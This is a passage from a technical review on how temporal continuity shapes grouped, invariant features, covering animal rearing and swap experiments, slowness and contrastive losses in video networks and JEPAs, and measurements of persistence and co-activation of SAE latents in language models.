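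Attention during the tests is unlikely to have caused the change Li and DiCarlo found, because the change appeared in the earliest part of the response, about 100 ms after an image appeared, and during tasks where object identity was irrelevant. But learning may still need attention, arousal or reward during exposure. Each recording site picked up an unknown number of neurons, so the size of the effect in a single cell is uncertain, although the single neurons they could isolate showed a consistent pattern. They did not measure whether the monkeys began to confuse the objects. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* reports that a model of plasticity in IT neurons predicts how human recognition changes after unsupervised exposure.

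### Rats that grew up with scrambled movies

The monkeys were adults, so the experiments show that experience can reshape tolerance but not that it created it. Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020), in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment*, studied development in the rat's primary visual cortex. They showed movies to 18 young rats for four hours a day, from day 14 after birth, about when the eyes open, until day 60. Eight control rats saw the movies in their normal order, and ten saw them with the frames scrambled. Scrambling leaves each frame intact but removes continuous motion.

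Matteucci and Zoccolan found that rats that saw scrambled movies had considerably fewer complex cells, and the ones they had worked less well. Their simple cells developed normally. This suggests that a young rat can learn its filters from the content of individual frames, but needs continuity over time to pool them properly.

That pattern favours some models over others. In the slow-subspace network of Kayser and colleagues, pairing frames at random destroyed the organisation of the filters as well as the groups. Berkes and colleagues, whose model has a presence variable for each group of filters, predicted in 2009 that simple cells would survive the loss of continuity but that the filters within each group would be less well matched in frequency. They also cite cats raised under a strobe light flashing eight times a second, whose simple cells had wider but otherwise intact receptive fields.

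The rats also kept some complex cells. The model of Berkes and colleagues is consistent with this too, since it formed groups even from shuffled frames. Alternatively, some pooling may develop before the eyes open, when waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* shows that slow feature analysis can learn complex cells from simulated waves. It predicts that newborn animals may already have complex cells in preliminary form.

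The rat experiment has a weakness that the monkey experiments avoid. A scrambled movie flickers at every frame, so the rats may have been reacting to the flicker rather than the missing continuity. Their simple cells were normal, which makes general damage to the cortex less likely, but flicker could still affect complex cells more than simple cells.

The other weakness is that continuous vision might only allow a built-in process to finish (a permissive role), without teaching the neurons which inputs to pool (an instructive role). *An early phase of instructive plasticity* reports both roles in ferrets, which were shown gratings whose stripes jumped between positions in a scrambled order. After six hours of this, a ferret that had already had three days of normal vision became more selective for the direction of ordinary smooth motion but not for the scrambled pattern, as if any stimulation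 would have helped. The instructive phase comes earlier, before animals normally begin to see. The rats may have had either kind of plasticity, but a permissive effect cannot explain the monkey results, because the monkeys' neurons changed according to the particular pairing they saw.

A test in the same brain area with a method closer to the monkey experiments found no effect. Crijns, Kaliukhovich and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity*, repeatedly showed eight rats a grating that changed to another with finer or coarser stripes. In the swap condition its orientation changed as well. The neurons responded to the change in orientation, but their orientation preferences remained as tolerant of stripe width as before. Primary visual cortex may be less plastic than IT, it may learn from temporal continuity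 only early in life, or this kind of tolerance may not depend on temporal continuity. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it counts against a temporal learning rule that operates everywhere and at every age.

There is less evidence from rats for areas beyond the primary visual cortex. CORDIS's *Invariant visual object representations in the early postnatal and adult cortex*, a summary of the group's European project, describes a second rearing study with recordings from a higher area called LL. It reports that without continuous input, both LL and the primary visual cortex failed to develop some important properties, such as encoding a stimulus's orientation regardless of its position, but it gives no measurements. SISSA's *Visual cortical neurophysiology* lists the 2020 paper among the laboratory's selected articles, but no later rearing study.

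### Chicks that grew up with smooth or jerky objects

Newborn chicks allow still tighter control of experience. They can walk on their first day and need no caregiver, so researchers can determine everything a chick has ever seen (*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*). *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes an automated method in which computers present virtual objects and record the chick's behaviour around the clock for up to two weeks, which removes experimenter error and bias.

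Wood and Wood raised chicks with virtual objects that moved either smoothly or non-smoothly. *Deep Learning to See* (2022) quotes their finding that chicks in the smooth condition learned to recognise colours and shapes and to bind the two, while the object recognition of chicks in the non-smooth condition was "severely impaired". The non-smooth condition is a good control for motion, since both groups saw objects move.

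However, the experiment measures behaviour, so a chick could do badly in a recognition test without having any trouble forming a representation. Chicks treat an object they see early in life as a companion, and one that jumps about may attract them less. Recognition also requires more than smooth motion. In the study of surface features, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed to recognise line drawings of them, even when the object had moved through a full range of viewpoints.

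One study reported that chicks with equal exposure to slowly and quickly rotating objects preferred the slow ones, but Lemaire (2020), *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, did not reproduce this. Chicks showed no significant preference with a simple blue cube, and strongly preferred the fast object with shapes like those in the original study. Lowering the frame rate from 120 to 24 per second did not restore the preference for slow objects. These results don't contradict the finding on smoothness, because an object can rotate quickly and still move smoothly, but they make a chick's preference for slow objects poor evidence that its brain seeks slow signals.

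### Learning rules that fit the results

The swap effect fits a trace rule, in which a neuron's lingering response to one image strengthens the connections that the next image activates. If learning works this way, responses to the second image of each pair should change more than responses to the first. Li and DiCarlo tested this in a third experiment with 31 sites, where the objects only grew or only shrank. The neurons' preferences changed more for the later images (*p* = 0.038). Their preferences also changed at a medium size that the monkeys had not seen during exposure, so the learning affected connections that different sizes share.

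The objective of slow feature analysis does not predict this asymmetry, because its value stays the same when two successive outputs are swapped. The asymmetry doesn't rule out the objective, though, because a learning rule that treats the two images differently, like the spike-timing rule of Sprekeler and colleagues, may still reach the same solution.

Other learning rules also reproduce the swap effect. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* obtains it by adding a predictive term to Hebbian learning, and *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* reports simulations based on associating images that are adjacent in time. The monkey data therefore support a family of rules in which temporal contiguity determines which inputs a neuron pools, but they do not favor one objective within that family.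 Li and DiCarlo called the effect "unsupervised temporal slowness learning" in 2008 and "unsupervised temporal tolerance learning" in 2010, a name that implies less about the mechanism.

All of these rules act while connections are changing, and a neuron's activity at one moment affects what it learns at the next. Standard language model training adjusts the weights to predict the next token, with no term that encourages similar activity at neighbouring positions. A transformer could therefore place two coordinates of a feature in one subspace for reasons unrelated to how long they persist. Whether token order still reveals those subspaces depends on the statistics of the trained network's activations, which cannot be learned from animal experiments.

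## Deep networks trained on video: from slowness penalties to contrastive learning

Researchers who trained deep networks on video often added a loss term that favours similar activity in neighbouring frames. A few of these terms compare the pooled activity of small groups of units from frame to frame, so the network learns which units belong together in a subspace. Most compare the whole output at once and do not determine how the units are grouped.

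### Penalties on change between frames

Mobahi, Collobert and Weston (2009), in *Deep Learning from Temporal Coherence in Video*, trained a convolutional network to name objects in photographs and, at the same time, to represent consecutive video frames similarly. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the activities of the next-to-last layer for two frames, the extra loss is

‖*z*₁ − *z*₂‖₁ for consecutive frames, and max(0, δ − ‖*z*₁ − *z*₂‖₁) for other pairs

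where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all units. The second part pushes unrelated frames apart until their distance reaches a margin δ.

They tested the network on COIL-100, a set of 100 objects photographed from 72 angles, with labels for only four angles per object. Adding unlabelled video of 40 similar objects on a turntable raised accuracy from 71.5% to 79.8%, and video of toy animals raised it to 78.7%. The network seems to have learned how things look as they turn, largely regardless of which objects were turning. Accuracy reached 92.3% when the video was made from the COIL-100 photographs themselves, but in that case the frame order revealed which test photographs showed the same object.

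Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Slow and steady feature analysis*, added a condition on how the representation changes. For three evenly spaced frames *a*, *b* and *c*, their loss favours

*z*(*b*) − *z*(*a*) ≈ *z*(*c*) − *z*(*b*)

so the representation may keep moving as long as it moves steadily. A point that travels round a circle by 5° per frame shifts by 0.087 of the radius each time, but its shift changes by only 0.008. Steadiness therefore tolerates a feature whose content changes smoothly, which plain slowness penalises. Both terms still compare whole output vectors, so neither assigns units to groups.

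Grouping enters with pooling. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Learning of Invariant Features via Simulated Fixations in Video*, computed filter outputs *y* = *Wx*, joined them in adjacent pairs, and gave each pair the output

*p* = √(*y*₁² + *y*₂²)

which is the square root of the pair's energy. They minimised

λ × sum over *t* of ‖*p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* + 1)‖₁ + sum over *t* of ‖*x*(*t*) − *W*ᵀ*Wx*(*t*)‖²

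together with a sparsity penalty on *p*. The second sum is the error in rebuilding the image patch from the filter outputs. With the slowness term, most pairs became edge filters a quarter cycle apart, like A and B in the moving-edge example. Without it, the pairs responded best to fine, grating-like patterns.

Zou and colleagues also stacked a second layer on the first and used a tracker to follow each patch, so that a moving object stayed in the window. Tracking made the second layer less tolerant of shifts but more tolerant of rotation and zoom, and improved recognition. This fits Berkes and Wiskott's finding, from artificial motion, that the groups reflect whichever transformations the sequences contain.

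*Unsupervised Learning of Spatiotemporally Coherent Metrics* (Goroshin, Bruna and colleagues, 2015) pooled rectified units in groups of four and penalised changes in each group's pooled activity, alongside a reconstruction term and a sparsity penalty. The paper compared this with two alternatives that used the same pooling. Sparsity on single units alone produced groups of dissimilar filters that did not tend to be active together. Sparsity on whole groups, which favours joint activity within a single frame, produced nearly identical filters in each group. The slowness term produced groups of similar but distinct filters, often with the same colours or structure. Penalising change over time can therefore group features that represent different appearances of the same thing, rather than the duplicates that can result from favouring joint activity within a frame.

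| Work | What the penalty compares | Groups | Test | Result without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobahi and colleagues | All units of one layer | None | COIL-100 accuracy | 71.5% and 79.8% |
| Zou and colleagues | Pooled pairs | 2 filters each | COIL-100 accuracy | 82.0% and 87.0% |
| Goroshin and colleagues | Pooled groups | 4 filters each | Retrieval of images of the same class | 0.281 (group sparsity) and 0.310 |
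| Jayaraman and Grauman | All output units | None | Accuracy on 25 toys | 24.6% and 42.8% |

Part of Jayaraman and Grauman's gain came from ordinary slowness, which reached 39.2% accuracy on its own. On a harder task, with 397 kinds of scene and about six labelled images of each, accuracy rose from 0.70% without video to 1.21% with slowness and 1.65% with both slowness and steadiness. Guessing would give 0.25%. Zou and colleagues gained between 4.0 and 5.0 points on three datasets and 8.1 points on a fourth, Caltech 101.

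These gains in recognition are weak evidence about whether the groups are real. Both pooled methods also fix the group size in advance and, like the bubbles model, return groups from any data. The filters change when the slowness term is present, which is better evidence for the groups.

### Collapse and its remedies

A network that gives the same output for every frame has a slowness penalty of zero. This failure is called collapse, and all the methods above need another term to prevent it. That term largely determines what the units represent, so it also affects whether groups can appear.

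Slow feature analysis avoids collapse with its variance and decorrelation constraints. VICReg, a more recent method, instead penalizes outputs that vary too little across a batch and pairs of outputs that are correlated. These penalties prevent constant and duplicate outputs but allow any set of uncorrelated slow functions.

Reconstruction is a stronger requirement, because the units must retain enough information to rebuild the input. Goroshin and colleagues rebuild the image from the individual units rather than the pooled values, because a linear decoder could not recover the detail that pooling removes. Reconstruction therefore preserves the content, carried by the activities of individual units, which may change quickly, while the slowness penalty applies only to the intensity, the pooled activity of the group. Of the three remedies, this comes closest to the definition of a group whose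 content changes while its energy persists.

The third remedy is to use negative samples, pairs of unrelated frames that the loss pushes apart. Mobahi and colleagues did this with a margin, as did Jayaraman and Grauman. Goroshin and colleagues object that the margin rules out a constant output but does not make the output informative. For example, ten units that take the values 0 and 1 can give each of 1,024 videos its own pattern, which stays the same throughout the video. Consecutive frames are then at distance 0 and frames of different videos are at distance 1 or more. With a margin of 1, the loss is zero for all such pairs, even though the output only identifies the video and contains nothing about what happens in it.

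Their measurements show a milder version of this problem. A two-layer network trained with the margin loss was best at finding frames from the same scene (a score of 0.378, against 0.300 for the slow groups) but worse than the slow groups at finding images of the same class (0.268 against 0.310). Temporal coherence alone is therefore a poor guide to what information a representation contains.

### Contrastive losses and the slowest functions

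Contrastive learning replaces the margin with a guessing task. In contrastive predictive coding, which Aäron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced in 2018, an encoder turns each piece of a sequence into a vector *z*(*t*). A second network summarises the vectors up to time *t* in a context *c*(*t*), and a matrix *W*ₖ maps the context to a prediction of *z*(*t* + *k*). The system then scores the true *z*(*t* + *k*) and several vectors from unrelated moments by their inner products with the prediction. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true vector.

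Bayes' rule gives the best possible score. If one candidate comes from the distribution of futures given the context, *p*(*x*′ | *c*), and the rest come from the overall distribution *p*(*x*′), the probability that a candidate is the true one is proportional to

*p*(*x*′ | *c*) / *p*(*x*′)

so the ideal score is the logarithm of this ratio, up to a constant. When the context is a single input *x*, the ratio equals *p*(*x*, *x*′) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*x*′)). This is the strength of the link between two inputs in Sprekeler's comparison of slow feature analysis with Laplacian eigenmaps.

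A related loss makes the connection to slowness explicit. Jeff HaoChen and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for altered copies of an image, but the algebra is the same for neighbouring frames:

*L*(*f*) = −2 E[*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺)] + E[(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*′))²]

Here *x*⁺ is a neighbour of *x*, *x*′ is an independent sample, and *f* is the network. Let *K*(*x*, *x*′) be the link strength. An average over neighbouring pairs is the same as an average over independent pairs weighted by *K*, so we can complete the square:

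*L*(*f*) = E[(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*′) − *K*(*x*, *x*′))²] − E[*K*(*x*, *x*′)²]

The last term does not depend on the network, so training fits inner products of low-dimensional vectors to the link strengths. If *K* is symmetric, the best fit uses the eigenfunctions of *K* with the largest positive eigenvalues. An eigenfunction φ satisfies E[φ(*x*⁺) | *x*] = λφ(*x*), so its lag-one correlation is λ and its slowness value Δ is 2(1 − λ). Apart from a constant function, which has λ = 1, the network therefore learns the slowest functions of its input, as slow feature analysis would with an unrestricted function family.

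Which clips a network learns to match determines which features count as slow. In a large 2021 study, Christoph Feichtenhofer and colleagues trained networks to match clips from the same video, and found that this can help even when the clips are drawn from a 60-second span. Few poses or movements last a minute, so a network can mostly rely on the place, the people and the kind of activity to match the clips.

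A more recent result covers methods without negative samples. LeJEPA pulls the representations of neighbouring views together and pushes the overall distribution of outputs towards a standard Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse it for a world with *N* independent Gaussian variables, each following

*z*′ = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

with the same ρ between 0 and 1. An unknown, possibly very nonlinear process turns these variables into images. Any output of the network is then some function of the hidden variables. If a fraction *w*₁ of its variance is linear in them, *w*₂ quadratic, and so on, the correlation between its values in neighbouring views is

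*w*₁ρ + *w*₂ρ² + *w*₃ρ³ + …

This is at most ρ, and reaches ρ only if the output is linear in *z*. The smallest possible loss is 2(1 − ρ)*N*, and a network reaches it only if its output is *Qz*, where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. Minimizing the loss therefore undoes the nonlinear process that produces the images, but recovers *z* only up to a rotation or reflection.

The hidden variables' shared ρ matters if the outputs are constrained only to be uncorrelated and have unit variance. Suppose one hidden variable has ρ = 0.9 and another has ρ = 0.5. The square of the first has a lag-one correlation of 0.81, which is still above 0.5, so a network with two outputs would represent the first variable and its square and omit the second variable.

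### Why rotation hides the groups

These losses depend on the network's output only through distances, inner products or the covariance matrix. Multiplying every output vector by the same rotation *U* doesn't change the losses, because (*Uf*)·(*Uf*′) = *f*·*f*′ and a covariance matrix equal to the identity stays the identity.

Suppose four outputs encode two circular features, with coordinates *a*₁ and *a*₂ for one and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the other. Rotating by 45° between *a*₁ and *b*₁, and likewise between *a*₂ and *b*₂, gives four units that each mix the two features equally. The rotation doesn't change the loss, so training does not favor the version where pairs of units form groups. The two planes still exist within the four-dimensional space, but finding them requires some other criterion.

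Learned predictors can make the ambiguity larger. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that when a predictor has zero error, any invertible linear map of the representation also allows zero error, because a new predictor can undo the map, apply the original predictor, and reapply the map. The representation's lengths and angles are then arbitrary, as well as its axes. If the covariance matrix is constrained, the remaining freedom is only rotations.

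The pooled slowness loss of Zou and colleagues selects planes but leaves the axes within each plane free, as we would want for a circular feature. Any rotation of all the filters leaves the reconstruction term unchanged, but in general only rotations within a pair, or a reordering of the pairs, leave the pooled outputs unchanged. The loss of Goroshin and colleagues also fixes the axes within each group, because rectification and the sparsity penalty both depend on individual units.

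### Using time to recover axes or blocks

Many papers study when temporal structure can remove the rotational ambiguity. The usual goal is to recover each hidden variable separately, up to order and sign, rather than to find multidimensional features.

David Klindt and colleagues argued in 2020 that hidden variables in natural video tend to change rarely and abruptly, and proved that this sparsity can make each variable identifiable. Suppose one variable changes by 1 while the others stay still. The absolute changes sum to 1, but after a 45° rotation two units each change by 0.71, and the sum is 1.41. A loss that adds absolute changes, as Mobahi and colleagues' does, is therefore lower on the original axes, while a loss that adds squared changes is the same before and after the rotation.

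The argument does not apply to a compass heading. As the heading turns, its cosine and sine both change, in proportions that depend on the angle, so no fixed rotation makes the changes sparse. The theory would treat the angle itself as the hidden variable, but no single continuous output can represent it. Recovering the plane of a circular feature is therefore a separate problem from recovering axes.

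Changes in variance over time can also help separate hidden signals. In time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka introduced in 2016, a network learns to tell which segment of a recording a sample comes from. If the hidden signals have different variances in different segments, the classifier needs their energies, and its last hidden layer becomes a linear mixture of them. Linear independent component analysis can then separate the energies.

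This method requires the variances of different signals to change in different ways. If two Gaussian signals always share a variance σ², the log-probability of a sample contains them only as

−(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / (2σ²)

so the classifier can learn their summed energy but not the energy of either one. The exception is useful for grouping, because signals with a common strength come back as one subspace energy. But the method would also merge the two unrelated features of the gated pair, which have a common strength too.

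In 2017 Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced a contrastive method for stationary signals, in which a network learns to distinguish real consecutive samples from samples paired at random. The network can recover the individual signals if their dependence on the past is non-Gaussian. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) explain in *DSReg* why some such departure from rotational symmetry is necessary. An isotropic Gaussian looks the same after any rotation. In their setting all the variables also have the same correlation ρ between consecutive frames, so rotation doesn't change the relation between frames either.

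DSReg, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses how each hidden variable affects the observations rather than how the hidden variables are distributed. A variable's dependency footprint is the set of observed quantities, such as pixels, that it affects. If position changes one set of pixels and colour another, a rotation that mixes position with colour makes both new variables affect both sets. DSReg therefore starts from a representation that is correct up to rotation and searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between variables and observed quantities. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each variable up to order and sign, provided that no two variables have the same footprint and that certain exact cancellations do not occur.

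The condition fails for variables with identical footprints, and they point out that a rotation within such a pair then cannot be detected. The cosine and sine of an object's heading would usually affect the same pixels, so their axes should stay undetermined. By the same reasoning, the plane they span could still be separated from variables with other footprints. This would identify a group without using temporal information, although the brightness and colour of one object might also share a footprint without forming one feature.

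Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, a network that aligns two views of the same thing recovers everything the views share as one block, separate from what differs between them. For video, this would separate persistent information from changing information. The persistent block may contain many unrelated features, so it corresponds to a shared timescale rather than a single multidimensional feature.

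### Predictive models and their preference for slow features

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) raise the older problem of slowness again in current research on world models, which are networks that learn how an environment changes. An encoder maps each observation to a vector, and a predictor uses that vector to estimate the vector for the next observation. The loss measures the error between the estimated vector and the encoded one, so the model need not predict every pixel.

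*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) shows that an encoder can minimise the VICReg loss without learning the scene. Suppose each video has a random background that stays fixed throughout, and the encoder copies only this background. Consecutive vectors are then identical, so the prediction error is zero. Backgrounds are independent across videos, so the outputs also vary across a batch and are uncorrelated. Every term of the loss is therefore zero, and the same solution minimises the contrastive loss of SimCLR in the limit of many negative samples.

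The experiments used a million 17-frame videos of a moving dot. The predictive models learned the dot's position well when the background changed at every frame. They failed when the background was fixed, even after separate tuning for each noise level, while a model that reconstructed the pixels succeeded except at the highest noise levels. Neither remedy for collapse prevented this failure, because both require representations to differ between videos but not within a video.

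Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, found the same preference in newer models. Their Pong game has a fast ball, two bats and a slowly changing score. They trained models with LeJEPA's Gaussian regulariser applied across episodes, across time steps, or across both, and then measured how well a probe could read each item from the representation. The table gives the error after tuning, where 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always guessing the mean:

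| Regulariser applied across | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Time steps | 0.022 | 0.972 | 1.002 |
| Both | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Requiring representations to vary across episodes favours encoding the score, while requiring them to vary over time favours encoding the ball. The bias towards slow features therefore comes from combining prediction with the method used to prevent collapse. Before tuning, the model regularised across episodes had an error of 0.999 for the ball, compared with 0.143 for an untrained network, so training had removed information about the ball. The representation had enough room for this information, with 192 dimensions for a game state of only six, not counting velocities.

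Karmann and colleagues describe such failures as a fundamental limitation of existing remedies. The Pong results only weakly support this, because tuning nearly fixes the problem. Their two more complex games are better evidence. On these, the model regularised across both had average errors of about 0.30, against 0.02 and 0.06 for their own method, which also predicts a representation of the difference between frames. They designed all three games themselves.

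Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that judging features one at a time misses part of what these models select. Under their assumptions, an ideally trained JEPA keeps the set of features *S* with the largest mutual information between its current and next values,

*I*(*Y*ₜ(*S*); *Y*ₜ₊₁(*S*))

among the sets that fit its capacity. Their example is a traffic light that changes at random but determines whether a cyclist stops or rides next.

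A simplified version shows why the set matters. Suppose the light is a fair coin toss at every step, and the cyclist's next state copies the light's current state. Neither the light nor the cyclist carries any information about its own future, but together they carry one bit about their joint future. Two independent binary features would each have to keep their value about 89% of the time to provide as much. A model with room for two bits would therefore encode the light and the cyclist rather than two independent features that persist less than this, even though the light and the cyclist each change as unpredictably as white noise on their own.

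Levy and colleagues found that, in controlled image sequences, an unpredictable feature became easier to decode from the representation as it became more useful for predicting other features. They also found that strengthening the links within one set of features could weaken the representation of a competing set.

This brings back the cross-component evidence that slow feature analysis discards. But a method that looks only for sets whose members predict one another would group the light with the cyclist, which are two features that each have a meaning without the other, as well as filters A and B, which belong to one feature.

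## Measurements of persistence and co-activation in language models

Language models are trained without the temporal loss terms used in the video networks, but their activations persist across token positions. Researchers have measured this persistence in whole activation vectors and in single SAE latents. Measurements on sets of latents are more relevant to grouping, but there are fewer of them.

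### Whole activation vectors

Lubana and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each token position. They took the activations at one position in many different texts, scaled them to unit length, and calculated

1 / (average squared cosine similarity between activations from different texts)

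If the activations were spread evenly over *n* orthogonal directions, the average squared cosine would be 1/*n* and the estimate would be *n*.

The estimate rises steadily with position in both models, and Lubana and colleagues infer that activations contain more concepts as the context grows. But the estimate is computed by comparing texts with one another, so it would also rise if texts became less alike as they went on. Its absolute value means little, since the scales of two plots for Gemma 2 2B on web text run from 90 to 120 and from 4 to 9. This gap could arise if only one of the plots excludes a direction that all texts share.

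They then measured autocorrelation as the cosine similarity between the activation at one token and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarity at a given lag depends on position in the text, so the activations are not stationary. This matters for the methods in the theory sections because, for example, the equivalence between slow feature analysis and Laplacian eigenmaps assumes stationary statistics.

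For comparison, Lubana and colleagues constructed stationary surrogates. For the dimension estimate, they shuffled the activations within each text. For the autocorrelation, they replaced the similarities at each lag with their average over all positions. Both surrogates give nearly flat curves by construction. They show what stationary activations would look like, but they don't test whether activations resemble their own past, since the second surrogate keeps the average similarity at every lag.

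In a third measurement, Lubana and colleagues tested how much of an activation its context could account for. They projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, the projection kept up to 80% of the variance across texts.

Some of this is inevitable, because enough vectors will span any space. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so 2,304 earlier tokens would generally account for all of the variance. The plots therefore include a baseline of random directions. On average, a random 500-dimensional subspace contains 22% (500/2,304) of a vector's squared length in Gemma 2 2B and 12% (500/4,096) in Llama 3.1 8B. The measured 80% is far higher, but random directions are a weak baseline. If activations vary mainly along a hundred or so directions, as the higher of the two dimension estimates suggests, then 500 activations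 from unrelated documents would also explain much of the variance.

The projection also sets its weights using the activation it has to match. When the same researchers trained a module only to predict activations in Gemma 2 2B, it explained 29% of the variance on stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) compared the autocorrelation of activations across layers. To compute it at lag τ, they subtracted the mean activation, scaled the results to an average squared length of 1, and averaged the dot products of activations τ tokens apart. At the embedding layer, this is approximately how much more often the same token recurs at that distance than chance would predict. In Gemma 2 9B, autocorrelation decays more slowly with lag in the deeper layers.

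To explain this, they trained a five-block transformer on artificial sentences. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which a fixed rule replaces with two symbols, and so on for five levels, giving 32 tokens. Symbols from earlier levels therefore govern longer stretches of the sentence. A symbol that governs four tokens becomes readable from the activations only at the fourth, and it then stays readable for as long as it helps to predict later tokens. In layer 4, the contributions of the three relevant symbols to the autocorrelation end at lags 2, 4 and 8, and together they account for 55% to 95% of the measured value. Most of the autocorrelation in this network thus comes from individual symbols that stay encoded, and little comes from links between different symbols.

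Like the contrastive losses, both autocorrelation measures are unaffected by rotation, so they cannot show which directions belong together.

### The signal along a latent's direction

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence one latent at a time. They used two kinds of SAE whose training ignores token order, called BatchTopK and Matryoshka, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they projected the residual stream onto its decoder direction to get a signal *p*, and defined persistence at lag τ as

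*R*(τ) = (mean of *p* at τ tokens after the latent fires − overall mean of *p*) / (mean of *p* where the latent fires − overall mean of *p*)

If *p* averages 1 overall, 5 where the latent fires and 3 ten tokens later, then *R*(10) is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the signal has not faded, and 0 means that it has returned to its overall average.

The control is text made by joining intact sentences from different documents, with no two consecutive sentences from the same document. The subject and style therefore change at every sentence boundary. This disrupts continuity less than the frame shuffling in the video experiments, which left none.

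Luo and colleagues measured lags from 1 to 512 tokens and fitted a power law to the decay. In both models and both kinds of SAE, persistence fell much more slowly in natural documents (an exponent of about 0.32) than in the control (0.87 to 0.92). According to these fits, natural text keeps 33% of its lag-one persistence at lag 32 and about 14% at lag 512, while the control keeps only 4% to 5% at lag 32. The decay rate varied widely across latents.

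A signal can score well on this measure without being carried from one token to the next. Suppose a latent fires only in legal documents, where *p* averages 2 throughout, and the other values are as in the example above. *R* will then be about 0.25 at any long lag because the later token is also in a legal document. Other latents can also keep *p* high, because many decoder directions overlap and *R* doesn't require the original latent to fire again.

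*R* can be too low for a multidimensional feature because it uses the signed signal rather than its energy. If the days of the week lie evenly on a circle, Thursday's direction is about 154° from Monday's. When a text moves from Monday to Thursday, the signal along the Monday direction falls from 1 to −0.90, although the model still represents a weekday just as strongly. *R* can therefore fall rapidly even when the subspace's energy persists.

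Luo and colleagues also tested whether past latent activity helps reconstruct later activations. They kept each SAE fixed and added a correction to its output. The correction sums the latents' decoder directions, each scaled by that latent's activity τ tokens earlier and by one learned weight per latent. The table shows how much of the remaining reconstruction error this removed on new documents, and how many weights were positive at lag 1.

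| Model and SAE | Error removed at lag 1 | Error removed at a longer lag | Positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) | 76% |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) | 91% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 82% |

The control for this test used the same targets but took the past activity from unrelated text. Its gain was slightly below zero, so the improvement depends on the true context. But these SAEs already explain about 93% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 73% in Gemma 2 2B, so the correction adds at most roughly 0.1% of the total variance.

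This is consistent with long persistence. When a subject continues, the current activation already contains it, so the SAE can encode it again at each token. Past activity can help only with what the SAE missed, and here only along the same directions.

Cagnetta and Acevedo report that SAE latents persist longer in deeper layers, and that the latents' average persistence correlates strongly with the total autocorrelation of the activations across several models and datasets. Removing persistent latents from the activations significantly reduced the autocorrelation, while removing a non-persistent one did not. Some connection is expected, since the autocorrelation of a sum of latents depends partly on the autocorrelation of each latent.

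Not every measure increases with depth. In 2026 work, Wes Gurnee and colleagues tracked the dominant concept in a model's activations and found the highest autocorrelation in the intermediate layers.

### Latents that fire near one another

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Yuxiao Li and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and clustered the latents by how often they fired in the same block of 256 tokens. This gave a few large clusters, which they called lobes by analogy with the brain. One lobe contained mainly latents for mathematics and code. Latents in the same lobe also had more similar decoder directions than chance would predict.

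A block of 256 tokens is often a paragraph or more, so these counts don't distinguish latents that fire on the same token from latents that fire many sentences apart. The lobes are also far too large to be single features. They show that a latent's subject matter is related to its direction, but they don't show which few latents might form a subspace.

Luo and colleagues used a shorter window and looked for a few partners for each latent. Their co-activation ratio is

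(number of times one latent fires within 16 tokens of the other) / (number expected by chance)

averaged over the two directions. A latent's eight highest-scoring companions are its partners. They found the partners on 2,048 Pile documents and ran their tests on other documents.

The highest possible ratio of observed to chance co-activation depends on how often the latents fire. If both fire on one token in 10,000, a firing of one would fall within 16 tokens of a given firing of the other about 0.3% of the time by chance, so the ratio can reach about 300. If both fire on one token in 100, it cannot go much above 3.5. Picking the pairs with the highest ratios therefore favours rare latents, which often concern specific subjects.

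The ratio also combines all lags up to 16 and ignores how strongly the latents fire. In the constructed example, the circle and the gated pair differed in how the energy correlation changed between lag 0 and lag 1, which a measure that pools lags can't detect. But a 16-token window could pair the Monday and Tuesday latents of a split weekday feature.

Luo and colleagues first looked at latents of their Persistent SAE, in which each latent keeps a decaying memory of its past activity. They show three groups of latents from Pythia-160M, about sports, clinical studies and family. Latents in the same group fire near each other much more often than expected by chance, while latents in different groups rarely do. They picked these groups to cover different topics and left out latents that fire on very common tokens, so the examples don't show how typical such groups are.

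They then used the Gemma 2 2B version to test whether a latent's partners follow the subject of a text. They took 256-token segments on four subjects from MMLU, a set of exam questions labelled by subject. They followed each segment with a new document, once on the same subject and once on a different one, so that only the subject differed. For each latent that fired in the first segment, they compared activity in the two continuations for the latent itself, its partners, and random latents that fire as often as the partners and have similar learned persistence.

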